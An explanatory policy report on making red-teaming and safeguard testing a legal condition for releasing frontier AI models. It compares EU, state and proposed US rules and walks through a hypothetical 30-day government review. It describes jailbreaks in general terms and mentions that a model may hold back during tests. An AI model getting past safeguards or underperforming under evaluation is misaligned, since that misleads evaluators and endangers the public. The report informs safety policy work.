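# Red-teaming as a condition of releasing frontier AI models, and the problem of users circumventing safeguards

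## What red-teaming, safeguards and release mean

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as attackers and try to make a system do what it should not. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) red-team their most advanced models before releasing them to the public, mostly voluntarily. Some lawmakers and researchers instead want a release condition, a legal rule that bars a developer from releasing a model until it has undergone, or passed, a specified test or review. The testing would cover dangerous capabilities, above all help with biological weapons, and how well safeguards keep users from accessing them.

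### Models, weights and release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The most capable model of one year is ordinary the next, so legislators look for measurable criteria. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares state, European and industry rules. It finds that American bills often define the frontier by the amount of computation used to train a model, along with the cost of that computation or the developer's revenue. European thresholds are lower, and the EU can also designate a smaller model directly.

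A threshold of this sort lets a developer know in advance whether the rule applies, but it is only a proxy for danger and becomes less accurate over time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the cost of building a system of any fixed capability has historically fallen quickly, so a later model can stay below a threshold that an earlier model with the same abilities exceeded.

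Training produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model.

Release means making a model available outside its developer. Most people use frontier models as a hosted service, in which the weights stay on computers the developer controls and users send requests over the internet. The developer can monitor use, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Limited access works in much the same way, but only selected customers may use the model. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave its Mythos model a restricted release in April 2026. According to CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human direction.

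A developer can also publish the weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it on their own machines and change it, and the developer cannot recall it. Intermediate options include hosted services that let customers retrain a model on their own data, but the UK AI Security Institute warns that this may also create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a user from getting dangerous help from a model that could give it. For example, developers train models to refuse certain requests and run separate programs that scan conversations for dangerous content. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should have blocked.

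A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of forbidden requests to the same model. It is more worrying than a jailbreak that works on only one question, because someone trying to build a weapon would have many questions and would not need to find a new jailbreak for each.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. It has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, but the effort required varied enormously. The institute compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes and an already public technique to jailbreak the earlier system. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new technique, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Such tests measure the time and skill an attack takes. A pass-or-fail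 result would make the two systems look equally well protected and leave out most of what the testers learned.

### Two questions under one word

People in the field use "red-teaming" for work on two different questions. The first is whether a model can do something dangerous. The second is whether a user who wants help with it can get that help from the model as released.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers should ideally run it with the safeguards switched off, since a refusal reveals little about the model's capabilities. Some of this work involves no attacker. For example, the UK institute asks each model more than 280 open-ended biology questions, with a similar set for chemistry, and compares the scores with those of people who hold doctorates in the subject. For release decisions, a model fails if it scores too well on enough tests of this kind.

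A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get past the safeguards on the version of a model that users would get. The testers pose as attackers, but red-teaming is only one source of evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also lists automated attacks by other AI systems and checks against existing collections of requests.

A model can fail a capability evaluation and still pass a safeguard test. Suppose testers switch off the safeguards on a model called Alder and give it to volunteers with no laboratory training. The volunteers then plan a difficult biological procedure far better than a comparison group with only the internet, so Alder fails its capability evaluation. The developer switches the safeguards back on, and hired attackers spend six weeks trying to extract forbidden answers without success, so Alder passes its safeguard test.

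Birch is a smaller model. Volunteers who use it do no better than people with a search engine, so it passes the capability evaluation. It fails the safeguard test because its safeguards are weak and an attacker gets around them in 15 minutes. But the attacker gets only a muddled, confidently worded text, with mistakes that a novice would not notice and could not fix. For biological weapons, Birch is therefore the less worrying of the two models.

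| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards give way |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Users cannot easily get forbidden answers, and the answers would add little. The safeguards are a reserve in case the evaluation missed something. | Users get forbidden answers, but these add little to what other sources offer (Birch). |
| **Dangerous capability found** | The danger is real, and public safety depends on the safeguards continuing to hold (Alder). | Users can reach dangerous help. A release condition exists mainly to stop this case. |

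All four combinations can occur, because more capable models are not automatically better protected. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (an R² of 0.097). Resistance seemed to depend instead on how much effort and money a developer had put into its defenses. The attacks covered many kinds of malicious request, so the figure is not specific to biology.

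Alder's position is also familiar in practice. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This finding is weaker than Alder's because the companies had not shown that their models were dangerous. They could no longer show that the models were safe, so they chose to rely on safeguards.

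The form of release can move a model from one cell of the table to another. If the developer published Alder's weights, anyone could easily remove the trained refusals and run the model without the monitoring programs, and the developer could not fix copies already downloaded. A model that was tolerable as a hosted service would move to the bottom right cell even though its capabilities had not changed. The decision to release a model's weights therefore depends almost entirely on the capability evaluation.

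A successful jailbreak does not always mean that red-teaming has averted a catastrophe. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions in a note beside its jailbreak results that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the measure does not assess whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

### From war games to the White House

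The "red" in red-teaming comes from military games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organization, ran simulations for the American government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The red team's task was to think like the opponent and find flaws that the planners had missed.

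Majumdar and colleagues credit the National Security Agency with bringing red-teaming into computer security in the 1980s, but it began earlier. The CyberWire reports that the US Air Force hired James Anderson in 1971 to run "tiger teams" against Multics, an early operating system. It also quotes an account of government scientists who spent more than a decade trying to break into sensitive computers and succeeded every time. Such consistent success by attackers is therefore not new, and people in computer security have usually responded by finding the hole and closing it.

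That response does not always work for AI. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which argues for merging AI and cyber red teams, says AI systems differ in that they often contain bugs nobody can patch. A developer who learns of such a bug may have to build defenses around it without knowing whether they will hold.

Few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term "red-teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. They argue that red-teaming originally questioned a whole project from its conception, whereas AI companies mostly attack a model they have already built. This criticism is relevant to any release condition, because it applies only after the developer has spent the money and wants to sell the product.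 A test at that stage can still stop a dangerous release, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether anyone should have built the model.

Red-teaming entered American policy in July 2023, when seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases of models more powerful than any then available. They were to give significant attention to how a system could lower the barriers to making biological, chemical or radiological weapons, which is a question about capability. Under a separate heading, they agreed to work toward sharing information about attempts to circumvent safeguards. They also acknowledged that weaknesses might remain "even after robust red-teaming" and promised rewards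 for outsiders who reported them.

The commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, as the Associated Press noted in a report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). A September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeated the red-teaming pledge but compared new models with the signing company's own best model, so that companies behind the frontier could make the pledge too.

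Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave legal force only to the reporting of red-teaming results. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which covers both questions. The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", broadly those that showed, or that someone could easily modify to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security. One example was making it substantially easier for non-experts to make biological weapons. Until the Commerce Department defined a more precise threshold, the reporting requirement covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

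The definition treated capability separately from safeguards, so a model counted as dual-use even if its developer supplied it with technical safeguards against misuse. Alder would have met the definition no matter how well it resisted attacks.

Developers of such models had to give the government the results of their red-team tests and describe what they had done to improve those results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on biological weapons and several other dangers, but the wording did not clearly require them to run a test. The reporting duty also did not make release depend on the results. A developer could have reported that its model gave novices substantial help with a weapon and that its safeguards failed within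 minutes, and then put the model on sale without breaching that duty.

President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Several states have since passed frontier AI laws, and a federal order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release. The 2023 order required developers to report test results but did not bind them to act on those results. Making the results binding raises three questions: how a required test would work and who would decide on its results, why users keep getting past safeguards that developers have put so much effort into, and what should happen when a model fails.

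## What it means for release to depend on a test

A release condition may require a model to undergo a test or to pass one. If the law requires only a test, the developer can release the model as soon as the testers finish, even if they found that it gives novices real help with a weapon. If the law requires a pass, the developer must wait until someone accepts the result. People call both "mandatory testing", and also use the phrase for laws that never delay a release.

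As of December 2026, the laws on frontier AI in force in the European Union and the United States require plans, tests and reports, but none requires an outside evaluator to approve a model before release. Several bills in Congress would go further, but none has passed. The American government forced two models off the market in June 2026, but it used export controls, which do not depend on any test.

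### Seven kinds of rule

Applying each rule to the same model shows how the rules differ. Suppose testers find that a model called Cedar gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, and that an attacker can get past its safeguards within an hour. Its developer wants to release it anyway. The rules below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. Publish a safety plan. The developer describes how it looks for dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. It can then release Cedar, unless the plan itself rules that out.
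2. Test and document. The developer has to run tests and record the results. It now knows what is wrong with Cedar, and perhaps the public does too, but it can still go ahead.
3. Give an evaluator access. Someone outside the company tests Cedar. If the law sets no timetable, the release may come before the findings.
4. Wait a fixed time. The developer hands Cedar over and may not release it for, say, 30 days. The evaluator can warn the company, the government or the press in that time, but on day 31 the developer is free to proceed.
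5. Carry out the evaluator's recommendations. Cedar stays unreleased until the developer has made the repairs on the evaluator's list.
6. Obtain permission. Cedar stays unreleased until an authority approves it, so an authority that does nothing keeps it off the market.
7. Obey a stop order. A court or agency can forbid the release, or order the developer to withdraw a model that is already out.

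The order of the last two is debatable, because a permission rule puts the burden on the developer to persuade an official before release, while a stop order requires the official to notice the danger, collect evidence and act in time. Stop orders come last here because they can end a release that every other rule on the list would allow.

American merger law is an example of a waiting period backed by a stop order. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and wait, usually 30 days. They can then go ahead unless officials stop the merger, which generally requires asking a court to block it. Several of the AI bills have a similar structure, though they differ on whether a court makes the final decision.

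The scale measures how tightly a rule binds the developer, not how good the tests are. A careless review with the power to veto a release could let through more unsafe models than a careful review without that power. A single law can contain rules from several points on the scale.

### Laws in force

The EU AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to red-team. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document that testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 55 sets no pass mark and does not require the provider to wait for anyone's approval, so it ranks on the scale as a duty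 to test and document.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025 as a way for companies to show that they comply, is stricter. Signatories promise to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and to release a model only if they judge it to be within that limit. They also promise to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and to give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on the market. This amounts to a promise not to release a model that fails, but the developer sets the pass mark and decides whether the model has met it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

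Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through experts it appoints. Under Article 93 it can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine of 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's rule before release is weak, so Cedar could go on sale in Europe, but the Commission would then have strong powers to take it off the market.

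California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not prescribe any particular test. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

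SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its framework as well as publish it. If Cedar's developer has written in its framework that it will not release a model whose safeguards fail within an hour, releasing Cedar breaks state law. But the developer wrote that condition and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The final law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the prohibition and largely follows California's approach of published frameworks and reports.

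Even the original version did not make release depend on an outside test. The developer would have judged for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and no official would have had to check that judgment before release. The state could have sued afterward. A lawsuit is a poor remedy for harm from a weapon of mass destruction, although the prospect of being sued might have made some companies more careful.

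According to ML Strategies, Illinois's SB 315 is the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. An annual audit gives an outsider access, but it isn't tied to the release schedule, so a company could release a model the month after an audit and replace it before the next one.

### Voluntary review in Washington

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to create a voluntary framework for federal review of AI models. Under it, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, reports that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

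The 30 days are also a maximum. A developer that offers only two days still counts as taking part, and the government cannot extend the review if it finds something alarming on the last day. The review period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

Outsiders know little about what the reviewers look for. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a classified benchmarking process involving the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency. The administration announced in early August that it had finished the framework on time, but Fortune (2026) reported that it did not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly reviewed a draft. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration the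 day after the announcement, and a statement from Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), complained of opaque standards for judging whether a model threatens national security.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is also voluntary and gives no one the legal power to hold back a model. President Trump and six technology companies signed it, and it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

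The government had already shown that it could stop a release without any of this. About two weeks after the June order, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak in Fable 5. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had refused a request to withdraw the models, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify it. Anthropic then shut off public access worldwide because it could not exclude foreign users, or its own foreign employees, in real time.

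Lau and colleagues report that White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could circumvent the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts doubted that any company could give one. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, which suggests the experts were right. The government settled for less, letting roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifting the controls entirely on June 30, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the reported jailbreak.

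This was in effect a stop order, the strongest rule on the scale, but it followed no published test, and there was no published standard Anthropic could meet to get it lifted. Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to customers vetted by the White House, simply because the White House asked. Lau and colleagues also cite Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's AI plan and was about to join OpenAI. He complained that the conditions for approval kept shifting and that even the administration did not know them.

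A statute could therefore both require developers to submit to a review and limit what officials may do to a model that has not been reviewed. Several members of Congress saw the June episode as a reason to write such a statute.

### Bills that would require a review

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the earliest of the current bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a program in the Department of Energy to evaluate models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including by red-teaming. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requests, including code, training data and model weights. The bill's text on Congress.wiki would prohibit anyone from deploying such a system without meeting those duties and set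 a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation.

The minimum penalty is unusual, since most penalties in this field set a maximum. But the prohibition depends on whether the developer cooperates, so a developer that took part fully in the testing and did badly would still have met the stated duties.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would impose a waiting period before release. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, the bill's main requirement is that developers register frontier models and give the NSA the weights and technical details at least 21 days before putting a model on the market. A company that failed to do so would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. Over 21 days the minimum would come to $2.1 million, which a company with billions in revenue might accept in order to launch three weeks early.

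A Warner bill from July 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by capability rather than computation. It covers any model that performs at a high level, or that someone could modify to do so, on tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition would catch a small but dangerous model that a computation threshold would miss. As a condition for release, however, it is circular, because a developer may need to test a model to learn whether the law requires submitting it for testing.

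Another proposal would have given an AI Safety Board 45 days' access to a model. Opponents blocked it in the Senate in September 2026.

The American AI Security Act would make release depend on the results of a review more directly than any of these. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

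The NSA would have 30 days. When Gottheimer announced the bill in September, New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* described a single possible extension of another 30 days. Deployment would then generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations. Although the bill does not call this a license, a recommendation that the developer could not carry out would work like a refusal. For instance, Cedar might never be released if the NSA recommended making it impossible to jailbreak.

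If the NSA misses its deadline, the developer may deploy the model. This protects companies from waiting a year for an answer and gives the agency a reason to hurry. But it also makes the bill's strength depend on how many qualified people the NSA can assign. If five large models arrived in the same month, a review could run past its deadline, and the developer could then release a model before anyone had finished measuring its dangers. If developers instead had to wait for an answer, the government could block a model by neglecting to review it.

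### Bills built around a power to stop

The most detailed proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines reporting duties, continuing outside assessment and an emergency power to halt a model, instead of putting every new model through a government review. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it, with Representative Lori Trahan as co-author.

The duties grow with the size of the company. Every developer of a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, would have to publish a report before or at release, including the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years, would also have to publish a framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit of whether it had done so. A very large developer, with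 more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department.

One clause is a registration requirement, though it resembles a release condition. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, but no test results. The penalty for not having one is $10,000 a day.

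The licensed verifier would have more influence. It would report at least every six months on whether the developer's measures achieve "acceptable" mitigation, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Regulations could make some corrections compulsory. But the bill itself does not require a developer to hold back a model until its verifier is satisfied, and the developer could release one between reports.

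If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by, for example, giving help with a biological weapon beyond what is publicly available.

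The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use, and can do so whether or not a verifier has complained. The procedure has several steps:

- The secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too close.
- A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
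- A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.
- The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The model stays off the market in the meantime unless the court decides otherwise.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. Courts could not review a provisional order until the final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds, so for up to 45 days a developer's main recourse would be to the department that issued the order.

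In Cedar's case, the developer could release the model after publishing its own unflattering results. Depending on how the secretary interpreted "imminent", the secretary could suspend the model at once, or could decide that a dangerous capability with weak safeguards is not an imminent catastrophe until there is some sign that someone is trying to use the capability.

The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A repeat of the June export controls on that ground would be unenforceable, though officials might still argue that they were acting on a lesser concern. States could not impose new obligations on developers in the areas the bill covers, including any requirement to obtain certification or approval as a condition of release.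 If the bill passed in this form, New York and California could not create such a condition, and the bill itself does not include one.

In a response to the June order, Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing and government power to block high-risk deployments. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government stop a release only through a court order. This would protect companies from the sort of treatment Anthropic received in June, but officials who believe a model is dangerous would have to persuade a judge, perhaps with classified evidence, while the developer waits to launch.

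*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another version in September. It would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court, so a company would have to sue to get a blocked model released, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to sue to stop a release. The senators had published no text and had not settled who would run the tests.

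### The bills after the midterm elections

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on September 29 that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election. The American AI Security Act was with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees a week after its introduction. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

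The FRONTIER Act has the broadest visible support. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the House floor in December.

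The election gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). With those majorities, Trahan, a Democrat who was reworking the bill, might advance it without Obernolte, a Republican who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so states could still be free to adopt their own release conditions. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

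The new majority still cannot pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree, and President Trump could veto the result. His June order disclaimed any power to license models. But his administration had taken two models off the market within the month, so it may object less to stopping a release than to being bound by a procedure.

The table compares the main instruments. It leaves out the Illinois audits, which are not tied to releases, and the proposals whose review terms are not settled.

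| Instrument and status | Who tests | What for | How long before release | Who can stop a release | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | The developer; the Commission may also test | Systemic risks | No fixed period | The Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall | No deadline |
| California SB 53 (in force) | The developer, under its own framework | Catastrophic risks | No fixed period; report due by release | Nobody, beyond the developer's duty to follow its framework | No deadline |
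| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer, under its own framework | Catastrophic risks | No fixed period; report due by release | Nobody; the final law dropped the deployment ban | No deadline |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Federal agencies | National security risks | Up to 30 days | Nobody under the order | The developer can proceed |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Energy Department | Dangerous behavior | No fixed period | The law itself bars release by developers that do not take part | No deadline for a verdict |
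| Secure A.I. Development Act (proposed) | NSA | Security risks | At least 21 days | Nobody on the results; fines for failing to give access | The developer can proceed |
| American AI Security Act (proposed) | NSA | Serious cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | 30 days, plus 30 | NSA, through its recommendations | The developer can proceed |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer; a licensed verifier for the largest companies | Catastrophic risks | No fixed period; verifier reports at least every six months | Secretary of commerce, if the risk is imminent | A provisional stop order lapses within 45 days |

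### A compulsory review without a veto

Suppose a law requires Cedar's developer to submit the model for testing by a government laboratory that cannot block its release. Whether the testing requirement is a release condition depends on what the developer may do during the test.

The law makes testing a condition of release if the developer has to wait until the laboratory finishes, even if Cedar can fail every test and still come out the next day. If the developer may release Cedar on the morning testing begins, the law requires a test but release does not depend on it. A fixed waiting period is a borderline case. Warner's 21 days would delay release, but the developer would wait just as long whether the NSA finished on day 10 or did not start until day 20, so strictly, release depends on the date of the handover and not on the test.

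The AI Risk Evaluation Act is harder to classify, because it bans deployment only by developers that aren't taking part in the program. If taking part means completing an evaluation first, the bill creates a release condition. If it means enrolling and answering requests, a developer could comply and still release its model before the evaluation is finished. The answer would matter more to developers than the size of the fine, and the Energy Department would probably settle it when writing the program's rules.

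A deadline can also change what a law requires. The American AI Security Act makes developers carry out the NSA's recommendations if the NSA finishes on time, but if it is late, the bill only makes them wait up to 60 days.

An evaluator without a veto may still influence a release if someone else can act on its findings. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers cannot stop a model, but they must report any imminent catastrophic risk they find within 72 hours to the secretary of commerce, who can. California's law could unintentionally have a similar effect. If a developer's published framework forbids releasing a model with a certain dangerous capability, and a government laboratory then finds that capability in Cedar, the developer would have to withhold Cedar or break its own framework, which is an offense the attorney general can take to court.

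## How a required test would run, from notice to decision

The bills before Congress include little detail about how a review would run day to day. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already test models before release by agreement with developers. Their experience gives a fair idea of what each step involves.

Suppose a law gives a government institute 30 days to test a new frontier model called Dogwood before the developer can release it. The institute can refuse permission to release. If the institute has not decided by the end of day 30, the developer may release the model, as it could under the American AI Security Act.

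### Notice and handover

The review starts when Dogwood's training passes the law's computation threshold. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so Dogwood's developer can notify the institute months before it has anything to hand over.

Early notice matters because preparing a test can take longer than the review itself. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network used to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack on its own. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it, so the institute may already need a harder test for the next model.

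The institute also has to keep its questions secret, since a model trained on them may score well from memory. The company Scale AI recently built a 600-question chemistry test with CAISI and kept the questions private for this reason, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

The 30 days should begin only when the institute has everything it needs. Otherwise the developer could use up a third of the review by sending an incomplete package. For Dogwood, the package would contain a version without safeguards, the version meant for release, the developer's own test results and possibly the weights.

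Without the first of these, the testers could mistake a refusal for inability. Say they put 100 questions about dangerous pathogens to the ordinary version of Dogwood, which answers ten correctly and refuses the other 90. It might be able to answer 80 of those, and a user with a good jailbreak would get the answers. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a completed task establishes a lower bound on what a model can do. A failed task does not establish an upper bound, and testers learn even less from a refusal than from a genuine failure. A vague answer is worse still, because they may not realize that the model was holding back.

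The version meant for release should include every safeguard the public version would have, such as the programs that scan conversations and the rules for closing suspicious accounts. Dogwood will seem easier to attack than it is if the developer leaves these out, and harder if the developer makes them stricter for the test and then relaxes them when customers complain. The institute therefore needs a record of exactly which version it tested and a way to check later that the public got the same one.

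The developer's test results save time, because its staff have worked with Dogwood for months and know where it is strong. But an institute that only repeats the developer's tests will miss the same problems.

The weights are the most useful part of the package and the riskiest to share. If the institute reaches Dogwood over the internet, the model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer may be able to see the test questions. This is a problem if some of them draw on secret knowledge of weapons, and AISI has named national security expertise as one of the main things state evaluators add. With the weights, the institute can run Dogwood in its own building. It can also retrain the model as an outsider might, which is essential if the developer plans to publish the weights. But each extra copy is another target for thieves, and the institute would have to guard its copy as carefully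 as the developer does.

### Thirty days with Dogwood

The calendar below is invented, and it assumes that the package arrives complete and that nobody falls ill.

| Days | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Setup | The institute isolates its test systems and confirms that the version without safeguards really does answer. |
| 4–13 | Capability evaluation | Dogwood turns out to give novices substantial help with dangerous biology. |
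| 8–17 | Safeguard test | A second team attacks the release version and finds a universal jailbreak on day 12. |
| 18 | Interim report | The institute shows the developer what it found. |
| 19–24 | Repair | The developer retrains the program that scans conversations. |
| 25–28 | Retest | The old jailbreak no longer works, but on day 27 the team finds a new one. |
| 29–30 | Report and decision | The institute has to decide with a known hole in the safeguards. |

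Computer time is not the main constraint. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Ten such runs would cost about $4,300 and take almost 18 days one after another, but the institute could run them side by side.

Adding people is harder. Someone has to read the results and work out whether a surprising one comes from the model or from a mistake in the test. In Zero Energy, for example, a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A laboratory study with human volunteers would hardly fit into the calendar, so the developer or the institute would have to run it earlier, on an unfinished version of Dogwood.

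Testers can quickly find a first weakness in a model's safeguards. AISI's red team got hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express. The team tells companies what it has found, and the companies try to fix the problem and report back.

In a compulsory review, the deadline would arrive during this exchange. Dogwood's red team has ten days for the first round and four for the second, when it must retry the old attack, look for variations and check that the repair has not created another weakness. When it finds the new jailbreak on day 27, the developer has no time for another repair. The institute can refuse permission, accept the weakness or, if the law lets it, approve a release to vetted customers only. If it has not decided by the end of day 30, the developer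 can release Dogwood even though both sides know about the jailbreak.

Another 30 days would allow about three more rounds of repair and retest. That might be enough to make Dogwood much harder to attack, but AISI's unbroken record of finding universal jailbreaks suggests that testers would probably still find one in the last round, as in the first. The institute therefore needs to know before day 1 how much resistance to attack is enough.

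A law could instead pause the time limit while the developer makes repairs. The developer would then gain nothing by working slowly, but it could no longer tell its customers when the model would be available.

### Testing again after a change

Approval covers the model the institute tested, but developers change their models often. The American AI Security Act would require a new review for a substantially modified version, but what counts as substantial is not obvious. Version numbers are a poor guide. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, had a median time of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy, a little over a third of the older model's. That is only one test, and both models succeeded in every run they finished, but a regulator would want to know about a difference of this size.

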